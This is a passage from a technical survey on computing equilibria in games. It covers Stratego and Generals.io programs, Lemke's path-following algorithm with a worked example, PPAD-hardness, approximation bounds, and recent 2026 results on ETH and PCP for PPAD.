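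Before each move, Ataraxos uses another network to generate many guesses of the opponent's hidden pieces, plays out the candidate moves, and updates its strategy for the current decision once more. A second penalty keeps the result close to the trained strategy. Without that penalty, searching made the program much weaker. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then exploits quirks of the program's own network that other opponents don't share.

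Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego program.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. Training took seven days on four GPUs, and the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

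The evidence for all three programs comes from matches. Their games are too large for the exact best-response computation used to certify Cepheus, and self-play with neural networks gives no useful bound on the error. The best available substitute is to have a strong opponent search for weaknesses. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for flaws, and earned $100 for each win. He won only once, which suggests that Ataraxos has no weakness that an expert can find and use within 20 games, but a computed best response might still beat it easily.

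DeepNash shows how much such results depend on the opponents. In 2022, it won 42 of 50 games on a website that most strong players had already left, against opponents who didn't know they were facing a program. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who played it beat it.

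## How can an equilibrium be found when two players' interests are not opposed?

The methods so far require one player's gain to be the other's loss. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not add up to zero, so player 2 has a payoff matrix *B* separate from player 1's matrix *A*. Minimizing player 1's best-response payoff is then no longer the same as playing well for player 2, so the linear program need not find an equilibrium. For two players with perfect recall, the sequence form can still be used to find one, with an algorithm that follows a path of straight segments through the players' strategies.

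### A small game with several equilibria

von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman (2002), in *Computing normal form perfect equilibria for extensive two-person games*, work through a small tree. Player 1 chooses L or R, and after R chooses S or T. Player 2 then makes one choice.

- After L, player 2 chooses *a* or *b*.
- After R and T, player 2 chooses *c* or *d*.
- After R and S, a fair coin decides which of these two choices player 2 gets.

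Player 2 sees which choice they face but not what player 1 did. The table gives the sequence-form payoffs, with player 1's first, already multiplied by the probability of the coin's outcome.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 11, 3 | 3, 0 | | |
| RS | 0, 0 | 0, 5 | 0, 2 | 12, 0 |
| RT | | | 6, 0 | 0, 1 |

The game has three kinds of equilibrium:

| Player 1: L, RS, RT | Player 2: probability of *a* | Player 2: probability of *c* | Payoffs |
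|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | anything from 1/12 to 1 | 11, 3 |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 4, 7/3 |
| 5/14, 3/14, 3/7 | 1/8 | 2/3 | 4, 3/2 |

The average of two equilibria is not generally an equilibrium. Halfway between the first (with *c* certain) and the second, player 1 would get 7 from L, 2 from RS and 5 from RT, but plays L only half the time and could do better by always playing it. If two points solve a linear program, so does every point between them. Therefore no linear program in these variables can have exactly the equilibria as its solutions.

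### From a linear program to a complementarity problem

In an equilibrium, complementary slackness holds for both players: each sequence either has probability zero or pays as much as the best alternative. The full problem is therefore to find *x*, *y*, *u* and *v* with

- *Ex = e*, *Fy = f*, *x* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ 0,
- *r = Eᵀu − Ay* ≥ 0, *s = Fᵀv − Bᵀx* ≥ 0,
- *xᵀr* = 0, *yᵀs* = 0.

The entries of *r* and *s* are slacks, which measure how far each sequence falls short of the best choice at its information set. The vector *v* now holds player 2's own payoffs.

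Only the last line contains products of unknowns. Neither product can be negative, so both are zero exactly when their sum is zero, and the sum simplifies to

*eᵀu + fᵀv − xᵀ(A + B)y* = 0.

In a zero-sum game, *A + B* is zero, so the products of player 1's and player 2's probabilities disappear, and the remaining linear equation sets the two players' bounds on the value equal. In any other game, at least some of these products remain.

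This is a linear complementarity problem, which consists of linear constraints and pairs of nonnegative variables. At least one variable in each pair must be zero. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel formulated the problem for game trees in *Efficient computation of equilibria for extensive two person games* (1996), and their formulation is about as large as the tree. If we knew which variable in each pair was zero, only linear constraints would be left. The small game has ten sequences, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose the zero variables, and the number doubles with every additional sequence.

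### Lemke's algorithm

Carlton Lemke's 1965 algorithm searches through these choices along a single path. It adds an artificial variable *z*₀ to the constraints, multiplied by a fixed vector chosen so that the enlarged problem has an obvious solution. It then changes the solution step by step until *z*₀ is zero, keeping at least one variable in every pair at zero. The solutions before that point are called almost complementary because they meet every either-or condition but *z*₀ is still positive.

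Each step goes from one corner of the set of feasible solutions to the next:

1. At a corner in the middle of the path, one pair has both its variables at zero. One of them has just reached zero, and the algorithm increases the other.
2. The remaining positive variables change in proportion, so the solution moves along a straight edge.
3. The edge ends when one of these variables reaches zero. If it is *z*₀, the solution is an equilibrium. Otherwise its partner is the next variable to increase.

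The path can't return to a corner it has already visited. Each corner after the first has exactly two edges that keep the either-or conditions, one for each variable in the pair where both are zero. The path arrives by one and leaves by the other, so returning would require a third. It can't return to the starting corner either, because only one such edge connects that corner to another. Since there are finitely many corners, the path must end, either with *z*₀ at zero or on an edge that goes on forever.

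Two technical problems remain. The first is that a corner can have more than two edges if two variables reach zero at the same moment. Such ties are common in trees, because a choice that play never reaches can be made in many equally good ways. The standard remedy is to break ties as if the constraints had been shifted by infinitesimal amounts. The second problem is that the path could follow an edge that never ends. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel ruled this out for an artificial column of ones, but von Stengel and colleagues describe that proof as very technical. Their own version avoids the difficulty because its path stays inside the players' strategy polytopes, which are bounded.

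### Starting from a prior

In their version, the user picks any pair of realization plans (*p*, *q*) as a prior, a first guess about how the players will behave. The enlarged problem replaces the constraints by

- *Ex + ez*₀ = *e*, *Fy + fz*₀ = *f*,
- *r = Eᵀu − Ay − (Aq)z*₀ ≥ 0, *s = Fᵀv − Bᵀx − (Bᵀp)z*₀ ≥ 0.

The players' current strategies are *x + pz*₀ and *y + qz*₀, where *p* and *q* are their priors. Each player follows the prior with probability *z*₀ and otherwise uses only best responses to the opponent's current strategy. At *z*₀ = 1 both players follow their priors, and at *z*₀ = 0 they use only best responses to each other, so their strategies form an equilibrium.

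Suppose that in the prior, player 1 uses L, RS and RT with probabilities 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35, and player 2 chooses *a* with probability 1/3 and *c* with probability 1/3. The algorithm takes five steps:

| After step | *z*₀ | L | RS | RT | *a* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
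| 3 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

1. Against the prior, RS pays player 1 the most (8, compared with 5.67 for L and 2 for RT), and player 2's best choices are *b* and *c*. As *z*₀ falls, the players shift toward these. But RS pays only when player 2 chooses *d*, so it gets worse. At *z*₀ = 9/16, L and RS both pay 4.5.
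2. With *z*₀ fixed, player 1 moves probability from RS to L until *a* becomes as good as *b* for player 2.
3. Player 2 now has to move from *b* to *a*, which makes L better. To keep L and RS equally good, *d* must become more likely too, and it does so only if *z*₀ rises again. The step ends at *z*₀ = 60/77, when RS is down to the share it has from the prior.
4. Player 1 no longer needs L and RS to be equally good. Player 2 moves from *b* to *a* until *b* is also down to its share from the prior.
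5. L, *a* and *c* are now the players' best choices, and they remain so while *z*₀ falls to zero.

The third step shows why the algorithm must let *z*₀ rise. A method that only ever lowered it would have been stuck at 9/16.

The prior determines which equilibrium the algorithm finds. If player 2's prior probability of *a* is 1/8 instead of 1/3, the path ends at the second equilibrium, where player 1 gets 4 instead of 11. Neither prior leads to the third equilibrium, but the algorithm can reach it by starting at the second equilibrium with *z*₀ = 0, using the constraints for the first prior, and letting *z*₀ rise. *z*₀ goes up to 3/8 and then back to zero at the third equilibrium. This works because every path has two ends. The path from the prior ends at one equilibrium and all the others are joined in pairs, so a game without ties has an odd number of equilibria.

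If the prior gives every action a positive probability, the end point is a normal-form perfect equilibrium, which is robust against some pattern of small mistakes. Along the last edge, every sequence has at least *z*₀ times its prior probability, and the final strategies are best responses to these slightly mistaken ones. In a two-player game, an equilibrium is normal-form perfect exactly when neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy. A strategy is weakly dominated if another never does worse and sometimes does better. Normal-form perfection doesn't guarantee sensible play at every information set, which requires a different kind of perturbation.

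### Short paths in practice

von Stengel and colleagues tested the method on trees with two actions at every node, in which the players alternate and each sees every earlier move except the opponent's last one. The payoffs were random whole numbers from 1 to 100. They compared it with the same algorithm applied to the normal form after merging redundant plans, on a 400 MHz computer.

| Tree nodes | Plans, player 1 / player 2 | Steps, sequence form | Time, sequence form | Time, normal form |
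|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127 | 16 / 128 | 94 | 0.89 s | 0.71 s |
| 255 | 256 / 128 | 192 | 6.0 s | 25.4 s |
| 511 | 256 / 32,768 | 398 | 50 s | too large to store |
| 1,023 | 65,536 / 32,768 | 984 | 464 s | too large to store |

The number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the size of the tree, as it usually does for the simplex method on linear programs. The running time grew roughly eightfold with each doubling of the tree, partly because the program used exact whole-number arithmetic. Lemke's algorithm can't use the fast floating-point arithmetic that linear programming solvers rely on, because rounding makes it numerically unstable.

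Random payoffs may make these games easier than real ones. Most of the equilibria were pure or required mixing at only a few information sets, unlike those of poker. The games also had very many equilibria. On the largest trees, 100 different priors led to an average of 99 different equilibria and about 22 different outcomes, since many of the equilibria differed only in situations that play never reached.

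### Games that force long paths

The best-known results on long paths concern the Lemke–Howson algorithm of 1964, an older, related method that works on payoff tables. It chooses one pure strategy of either player and drops the either-or condition for that strategy until the path ends. With *d* strategies per player, there are 2*d* possible starts.

Savani and von Stengel (2006), in *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games*, constructed tables for which the number of steps grows exponentially with *d*, the number of strategies per player, even from the best start. According to Savani's *Finding Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games*, the shortest path grows like φ^(3*d*/4), where φ ≈ 1.618 is the golden ratio, so ten more strategies per player make it about 37 times as long. *Imitation Games and Computation* describes another way to construct such tables, which uses payoff matrices that Walter Morris constructed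 in 1994 for a related algorithm as player 1's payoffs and rewards player 2 for matching player 1's choice.

A payoff table can be written as a small tree in which player 1 picks a row and player 2 picks a column without seeing the row, so these games can be used to test tree algorithms. But the theorem doesn't automatically apply to all of them. The Lemke–Howson algorithm can't run on the sequence form, because it starts from a complete plan, and in a tree one plan usually involves several sequences. The theorem does apply to Wilson's 1972 method, which runs Lemke–Howson on plans generated from the tree.

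Lemke's algorithm can start from infinitely many priors, so long paths from each of 2*d* starts don't imply a long path from every prior. Von Stengel and colleagues still acknowledge that their kind of method takes exponentially many steps on some constructed games. No polynomial-time alternative is known, and one is unlikely to exist because the problem is PPAD-complete.

### Enumeration and integer programming

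Support enumeration guesses which pure strategies each player uses, solves the linear equations that make these strategies equally good, and checks that no other strategy is better. It finds the equilibrium of Savani and von Stengel's square tables immediately, because both players use all their strategies in it. They therefore built tables with twice as many columns as rows, on which support enumeration also takes exponential time on average.

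von Stengel compares two ways of finding all equilibria of an *n* × *n* table without ties. Support enumeration has to check about 4ⁿ/√(π*n*) combinations, while listing the corners of one player's best-response polytope involves at most about 2.6ⁿ/√*n*. With 20 strategies per player, that is 138 billion combinations compared with 40 million corners.

Trying small supports first is often a faster way to find a single equilibrium. Jiang (2004), in *Computational Techniques for Finding Nash Equilibria of Perfect Recall Games*, reports that such a search by Ryan Porter and colleagues outperformed Lemke–Howson on their two-player test games. The advantage disappears on game trees, where the number of supports is exponential even with only one plan per player. Jiang suggests guessing which sequences have positive probability instead, but doesn't test the idea. The small game has 7 × 9 = 63 such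 guesses, and each requires solving a linear program. Kuhn poker has 343 × 729 = 250,047 guesses.

Mixed-integer programming hands the guessing to a general solver. We add a variable *b(σ)* for every sequence, which must be 0 or 1, and replace the product condition by

*x(σ)* ≤ *b(σ)*, *r(σ)* ≤ *M*(1 − *b(σ)*),

with the same for player 2, where *M* is a number as large as any slack needs to be. If *b(σ)* is 1, the sequence must be a best choice, and if it is 0, its probability must be zero. The solver fixes these variables one after another and discards whole groups of combinations when the remaining linear program has no solution. In the worst case this still takes exponential time.

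The advantage of this approach is control over which equilibrium it finds. The players' equilibrium payoffs are *u*₀ and *v*₀, the first entries of *u* and *v*, so the solver can maximize *u*₀ + *v*₀ as an ordinary linear objective. In the small game it would return the first equilibrium, with a total payoff of 14, which Lemke's algorithm finds only from some priors. von Stengel cites a 1989 proof by Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel that finding an equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard even for payoff tables.

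## How hard is it to find an equilibrium when two players' interests are not opposed?

Lemke's algorithm takes exponentially many steps on some general-sum games, and no known method avoids this. Computer scientists usually explain such failures by proving that a problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause, such as "*p* or not *q* or *r*", has at most three literals (variables or their negations).

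Finding an equilibrium is probably not NP-hard, as Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou pointed out around 1990. Suppose a fast procedure could turn any logical formula into a two-player game, and any equilibrium of the game revealed whether the formula can be satisfied. By Nash's theorem, the game has an equilibrium even when the formula is unsatisfiable. That equilibrium would be a short, easily checked proof that the formula is unsatisfiable, and few researchers believe that all unsatisfiable formulas have short proofs.

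### The End-of-a-Line problem

In 1994 Papadimitriou proposed classifying problems like this by the argument that guarantees they have a solution. For equilibria, the argument is about paths in a finite directed graph. If every node has at most one incoming and one outgoing edge, the edges form separate paths and cycles. A node with an outgoing edge but no incoming one starts a path, which must end at another node.

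End-of-a-Line turns this into a search problem. The nodes are all strings of *m* bits, so there are 2^*m* of them, and two circuits describe the edges. The circuit *S* computes a node's successor and *P* its predecessor, and each returns the node itself if there is none. The string 00…0 has a successor but no predecessor. The task, as Rubinstein (2016) defines it in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, is to find a string *x* with

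*P(S(x))* ≠ *x*, or *S(P(x))* ≠ *x* and *x* ≠ 00…0.

The last node of a path meets the first condition, and the first node of any path except the known one meets the second. For example, eight nodes could form the paths 000 → 101 → 011 → 110 and 010 → 100 and the cycle 001 → 111 → 001. The solutions are 110, 100 and 010.

With 100 bits, a path can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ nodes, too many to visit one by one. Rubinstein notes that an algorithm that only evaluates the circuits, without examining how they work, provably needs exponentially many evaluations in the worst case.

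PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to End-of-a-Line in polynomial time. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if End-of-a-Line also reduces to it in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would give one for every problem in PPAD.

Any end of any path counts as a solution. Finding the end of the path that starts at 00…0 is apparently much harder. Paul Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Rahul Savani proved that finding the specific equilibrium that the Lemke–Howson algorithm finds is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

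### Equilibria as ends of paths

Path-following algorithms show that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is in PPAD. The nodes of the PPAD graph are the corners that Lemke's algorithm could visit. Listing the variables that are positive at a corner is enough to name it, and bit strings that don't name such a corner become isolated nodes. Given a corner's name, a polynomial-size circuit can find the neighboring corners by solving linear equations, as the algorithm does in one step.

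End-of-a-Line also requires a way to tell which neighbor comes next and which came before. Michael Todd showed in the 1970s that the sign of a determinant, calculated from the equations at the corner, determines this consistently along the whole path. The starting corner plays the role of 00…0, and every other end is an equilibrium. Since the sequence form is about as large as the tree, the argument works for trees with perfect recall as well as for payoff tables.

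### Doing arithmetic with games

Proving that the problem is PPAD-complete requires turning any End-of-a-Line instance into a game whose equilibria reveal an end. Constantinos Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou developed the method in the mid-2000s for games with more than two players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon adapted it to two-player games. The method has three main steps.

1. Draw the paths inside a high-dimensional cube and define a continuous function *f* that moves every point a little. Near a path, *f* moves points along it, and far from all paths it moves them in a fixed default direction. The movements cancel only near an unknown end, so a fixed point, where *f(x)* = *x*, reveals one.
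2. Write *f* as a circuit of simple arithmetic gates and connect its outputs back to its inputs. This is a generalized circuit, meaning one that can contain loops. Values that satisfy every gate form a fixed point.
3. Replace each gate with a small game in which a player's probability of choosing 1 rather than 0 represents a number.

In an addition gate, players A and B play 1 with probabilities *a* and *b*, and player C should play 1 with probability *c* = *a + b*, or 1 if the sum is larger than 1. A helper chooses between "sum", which gives the helper a payoff of 1 for each of A and B who plays 1, and "output", which gives a payoff of 1 if C plays 1. The helper's expected payoff is *a + b* for "sum" and *c* for "output". C gets 1 for playing 1 when the helper chooses "sum" and for playing 0 when the helper chooses "output".

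If *c* were less than *a + b*, the helper would always choose "sum" and C would always play 1, so *c* would be 1 and *a + b* would have to be greater than 1. If *c* were greater than *a + b*, the helper would always choose "output" and C would always play 0, so *c* would be 0, which contradicts *c* being greater than *a + b*. So every equilibrium has *c* = min(*a + b*, 1).

A comparison gate works similarly. The helper chooses between an option with payoff *a* and one with payoff *b*. C earns 1 for playing 1 when the helper picks the second option, or for playing 0 when the helper picks the first. Then *c* is 1 if *b* is larger, 0 if *a* is larger, and anything from 0 to 1 if they are equal. No continuous game could avoid this freedom at ties, because a circuit may require *c* to be 1 when *c* is below 1/2 and 0 when it is above, and only a tie at 1/2 can meet that requirement.

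To reduce the number of players to two, player 1 acts for A, B, C and the other characters who represent numbers, while player 2 acts for the helpers. Each player picks one of their characters and a move for that character. A side game like matching pennies makes both players pick each of their characters about equally often.

With a thousand characters, each gets only about a thousandth of the probability, so a player loses very little by violating a gate. The proof therefore shows hardness only for approximate equilibria with a small ε. Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng showed that the problem remains PPAD-complete when ε shrinks like a power of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of strategies per player. So no algorithm for general-sum games can run in time polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/ε, as CFR does in zero-sum games, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

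Adding a little random noise to the payoffs doesn't help either, although similar noise helps the simplex method. An equilibrium of the noisy game is an approximate equilibrium of the original, so a method that is fast on noisy games would also find approximate equilibria of the original quickly. The same theorem rules this out unless fast randomized algorithms exist for PPAD.

These results apply to trees because any payoff table can be written as a tree with the same equilibria. For an *n* × *n* table, the tree has only *n*² + *n* + 1 nodes, and it has perfect recall because each player moves only once. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player general-sum tree game with perfect recall is therefore PPAD-complete.

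### Finding a good equilibrium

Players may care which equilibrium an algorithm returns. Gilboa and Zemel proved that finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard. The argument against NP-hardness doesn't cover this problem, because Nash's theorem doesn't guarantee an equilibrium with a high payoff. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm later gave a construction that shows why the problem is hard.

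Given a formula with *n* variables, each player names a literal, a variable or a clause, or chooses a fallback option. The table gives one player's payoff for each choice, and the other's payoffs follow the same rules.

| Own choice | Opponent names a literal | Opponent names a variable or clause | Opponent chooses the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | *n* − 1, or *n* − 4 if the two contradict each other | *n* − 4 | 0 |
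| Variable | *n*, or 0 if the literal is about this variable | *n* − 4 | 0 |
| Clause | *n*, or 0 if the literal is in this clause | *n* − 4 | 0 |
| Fallback | *n* − 1 | *n* − 1 | a tiny positive amount |

If an assignment satisfies the formula, each player can name one of its *n* true literals uniformly at random, and both get *n* − 1. Naming a variable instead gives a payoff of *n* with probability (*n* − 1)/*n* and 0 otherwise, so the average is the same. Naming a clause gives no more on average, because the clause contains at least one of the true literals, so neither player gains by deviating.

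Both players choosing the fallback is always an equilibrium too, though it gives them almost nothing. The game has no other equilibria. When neither player chooses the fallback, their payoffs add up to at most 2*n* − 2, and they reach this total only by naming two literals that don't contradict each other. Either player could get *n* − 1 by switching to the fallback, so in an equilibrium without it the payoffs must always reach the total. The players must then cover every variable equally often, or one of them could gain by naming a variable covered less often. They must also satisfy every clause, or one of them could get *n* by naming an unsatisfied clause.

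An algorithm that could find the best equilibrium, or even one with at least a hundredth of the best total payoff, would therefore solve 3-SAT, as would one that could decide whether a game has more than one equilibrium. But finding a single equilibrium of this game is trivial.

### Accepting a constant error

A fixed error, such as 1 percent of the payoff range, might be acceptable. From here on, all payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

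An error of 1/2 is easy to achieve. Let *i* be any row, column *j* player 2's best response to *i*, and row *k* player 1's best response to *j*. Player 2 plays *j*, and player 1 plays *i* and *k* with probability 1/2 each. Player 1 could gain at most half the difference between the two rows' payoffs against *j*. Player 2 could gain nothing in the half of cases where player 1 plays *i*, and at most 1 in the other half. The method works just as well on trees, where it takes two best-response passes.

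Better polynomial-time methods exist for games given as payoff tables. Argyrios Deligkas, Michail Fasoulakis and Evangelos Markakis reduced the error to 1/3 in 2023, and a later paper, *A simple algorithm breaking the 1/3 barrier*, goes below that.

For any smaller constant, Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found a simple method in 2003. Take an exact equilibrium and draw *k* pure strategies at random from player 2's mixed strategy. If player 2 instead plays a uniform mixture of these draws, each of player 1's rows has nearly the same average payoff as before. The probability that a given row is off by more than ε/2 is at most 2e^(−*k*ε²/2), so with

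*k* > 2 ln(2*n*)/ε²

draws, some sample works for all *n* rows at once. The rows that player 1 uses were best responses before and are now within ε of the best. The same applies with the players swapped, so every game has an ε-equilibrium in which both players mix uniformly over *k* draws.

The algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium without knowing the exact one, by checking every pair of lists of length *k*. There are *n*^(2*k*) pairs, so for a fixed ε the running time is *n*^(O(log *n*)), which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. The algorithm isn't practical, because *k* is already about 1,500 with 1,000 strategies per player and ε = 0.1.

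The algorithm's importance is theoretical. If finding an ε-equilibrium of a game given as a payoff table were PPAD-complete for a constant ε, every problem in PPAD could be solved in roughly *n*^(log *n*) time. The strongest possible lower bound is that *n*^(log *n*) time is necessary, and researchers have proved such bounds only by assuming that some other problem takes exponential time.

### Two exponential-time assumptions

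The exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is the assumption that 3-SAT with *n* variables takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some *c* > 0. Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein used it in 2015 to study ε-equilibria whose total payoff is close to the best possible. They turned formulas into tables with about *N* = 2^(√*n*) rows. Since

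*N*^(log *N*) = 2^((log *N*)²) = 2^*n*,

an algorithm substantially faster than *N*^(log *N*) would solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time.

This result does not apply to finding an arbitrary ε-equilibrium, for which Rubinstein needed a different assumption, called ETH for PPAD. The assumption is that solving End-of-a-Line with circuits of total size *n* takes time 2^(Ω̃(*n*)), where the tilde means that the exponent may be smaller than *n* by logarithmic factors. Under this assumption, Rubinstein proved that for some constant ε > 0, finding an ε-equilibrium of an *n* × *n* table takes time *n*^(log^(1−o(1)) *n*), which almost matches the running time of the sampling method.

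The size calculation is the same as before, but a table with 2^(√*n*) rows has room for only about √*n* bits in each pure strategy, so each strategy can describe only a small part of a point in the cube. In Rubinstein's game, player 1 wants their point to match player 2's, and player 2 wants theirs to match *f* of player 1's, so both are satisfied only at a fixed point. Player 2 has to compute each coordinate of *f* from a few coordinates of the input. Rubinstein made this possible by encoding the nodes of the path in an error-correcting code, so that a few wrong coordinates don't matter, and attaching a proof of validity that can be checked by reading small pieces of it.

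On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that the original ETH is false. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, its algorithm counts the solutions of a formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses, each of any fixed length, in time

(*n* + *m*)^(O(1)) · 2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*))).

The proof assistant Lean has checked a version with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Szeider confirmed in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the Lean statement expresses the intended result. A day after the announcement, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented an independently discovered algorithm, also formalized in Lean.

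The new algorithm has no practical use. Szeider calculated that it tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. But it contradicts the assumption behind Braverman, Ko and Weinstein's theorem, so the theorem as stated no longer rules anything out. Their conclusion could still be true, and a weaker assumption would give nearly the same bound. If 3-SAT takes time 2^(*n*^(1−o(1))), which the new algorithm doesn't contradict, the same tables show that finding a nearly best ε-equilibrium takes time *N*^(log^(1−o(1)) *N*). *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) cites a similar repair for a different problem. The day after the announcement, Pasin Manurangsi restated a hardness result about dense parts of networks under an assumption called Almost-ETH.

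Rubinstein's theorem still holds, but the refutation affects End-of-a-Line. A 3-SAT formula can express that some string *x* is the end of a path, using one variable for each bit and gate in a few copies of the circuits. The new algorithm can decide whether the formula has a solution and then find one by fixing the bits of *x* one at a time. End-of-a-Line with *g* gates therefore doesn't require 2^(*cg*) steps for any constant *c* > 0. The proof that black-box algorithms need exponentially many evaluations doesn't apply, because this algorithm uses the wiring of the circuits.

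But the saving in the exponent is only a factor of roughly √(log *g*)/log log *g*, and ETH for PPAD allows a saving of any fixed power of the logarithm, so the hypothesis as Rubinstein stated it has not been refuted. The PPAD-completeness results don't depend on either assumption.

### Why trees may be harder than tables

The sampling method doesn't give a comparable algorithm for trees, because a tree's plans correspond to a table's rows, and a player with *d* information sets and two actions at each has up to 2^*d* plans. The number of draws needed, *k*, grows in proportion to *d*, so every tree game has an ε-equilibrium in which the players mix over a reasonable number of plans. But searching for one means trying about 2^(*dk*) lists of *k* plans. For a general-sum game with the tree of 13-card Kuhn poker and ε = 0.1, the search would cover lists of about 3,700 plans, each chosen from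 67 million.

There is also evidence that no other method will do much better. Rubinstein (2015) proved in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* that, for some constant ε > 0, finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-complete in games with many players who each have two actions and interact with only a few others. Comparison gates are unreliable near ties, so Chen, Deng and Teng's earlier construction averaged the function's values at many shifted points. The shifts had to be tiny, which required very precise gates. Rubinstein used a function for which a constant number of points is enough, so the gates can be off by a constant amount.

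Rubinstein showed, as a corollary, that finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of a two-player game with private types is PPAD-complete for some constant ε, even with a constant number of actions. A type is information that only one player sees, such as a card. The idea is to treat each character from the gate games as a type. Chance picks a random pair of characters who interact, player 1 learns the first and player 2 learns the second, and they play that pair's small game. Each player acts once, so the tree has only a few leaves per gate.

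What this means for tree games depends on how ε is measured.

- If it is measured for each type, no player can gain more than ε after learning their type. Every gate then has to work approximately.
- If it is measured on average, no player can gain more than ε before learning their type. This is the usual meaning of ε-equilibrium in a tree. Some types can play terribly as long as they are rare. With 1,000 equally likely types, one type that loses 0.5 costs the player only 0.0005 overall.

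The 2015 argument supports only the per-type version. To apply it to trees, we have to divide ε by the number of types, because if the overall gain is below that quotient, no type can gain more than ε. This gives hardness for an ε that shrinks as the tree grows, which Chen, Deng and Teng's theorem already implied.

The version with averages requires the circuit problem to be hard even when a small fraction of the gates fail completely. Yakov Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured this in 2016. The conjecture is called PCP for PPAD, after the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proofs") theorem, which gives a similar result for NP. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) states the conjecture as follows. For some constants τ and γ greater than zero, it is PPAD-hard to find values for a generalized circuit that satisfy at least a fraction 1 − γ of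 the gates to within τ, even if each value feeds into at most two gates.

Allowing too much error makes the problem easy. With no broken gates, *Pure-Circuit* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem is hard for every tolerance below 1/10, and *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a tolerance of 1/6. The 2026 paper also gives fractions of broken gates above which some versions of the problem become easy. The conjecture is about constants well below these limits.

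Babichenko and colleagues had hoped to use the conjecture to prove the *n*^(log *n*) lower bound on tables, but Rubinstein proved that bound without it. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) shows that the conjecture is needed for a natural problem about markets. For a broad class of markets, finding prices at which every buyer gets a nearly optimal bundle of goods is PPAD-hard for a constant error if and only if the conjecture is true. The paper also notes that the conjecture is equivalent to hardness for many-player games in which a small fraction of the players may play arbitrarily badly.

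This equivalence connects PCP for PPAD to trees. If the average gain over all types is at most ε, then the types that can gain more than √ε have total probability at most √ε. In the game with private types, each type has roughly the same probability, so an ε-equilibrium of the tree leaves only a small fraction of the gates broken. If PCP for PPAD holds, finding an ε-equilibrium of a two-player tree game is therefore PPAD-complete for some constant ε. In that case, the sampling method has no counterpart for trees unless all of PPAD can be solved in *n*^(O(log *n*)) time.

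OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the release, lists it as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". Quasilinear means that making the circuit robust against broken gates increases its size only by logarithmic factors. Together with ETH for PPAD, the theorem implies that finding a constant-error equilibrium in a game tree takes nearly exponential time in the size of the tree.

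The release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026). Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42 percent of the results had complete Lean certificates, that OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and that 14 others had needed repairs. Other papers from the same month, including *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), still treat PCP for PPAD as an assumption.

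## Can the computed strategies be made sensible in situations that should never arise?

An equilibrium strategy guarantees its user the value of the game, but it may fail to exploit an opponent's mistakes. Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer noticed this in 1997 in strategies computed with the sequence-form linear program, as Miltersen and Sørensen (2007) recount in *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game*. Suppose player 1 can win $1 against good play, but player 2 makes a mistake that lets player 1 win $10,000 at once. A strategy that collects only the $1 is still minimax optimal.

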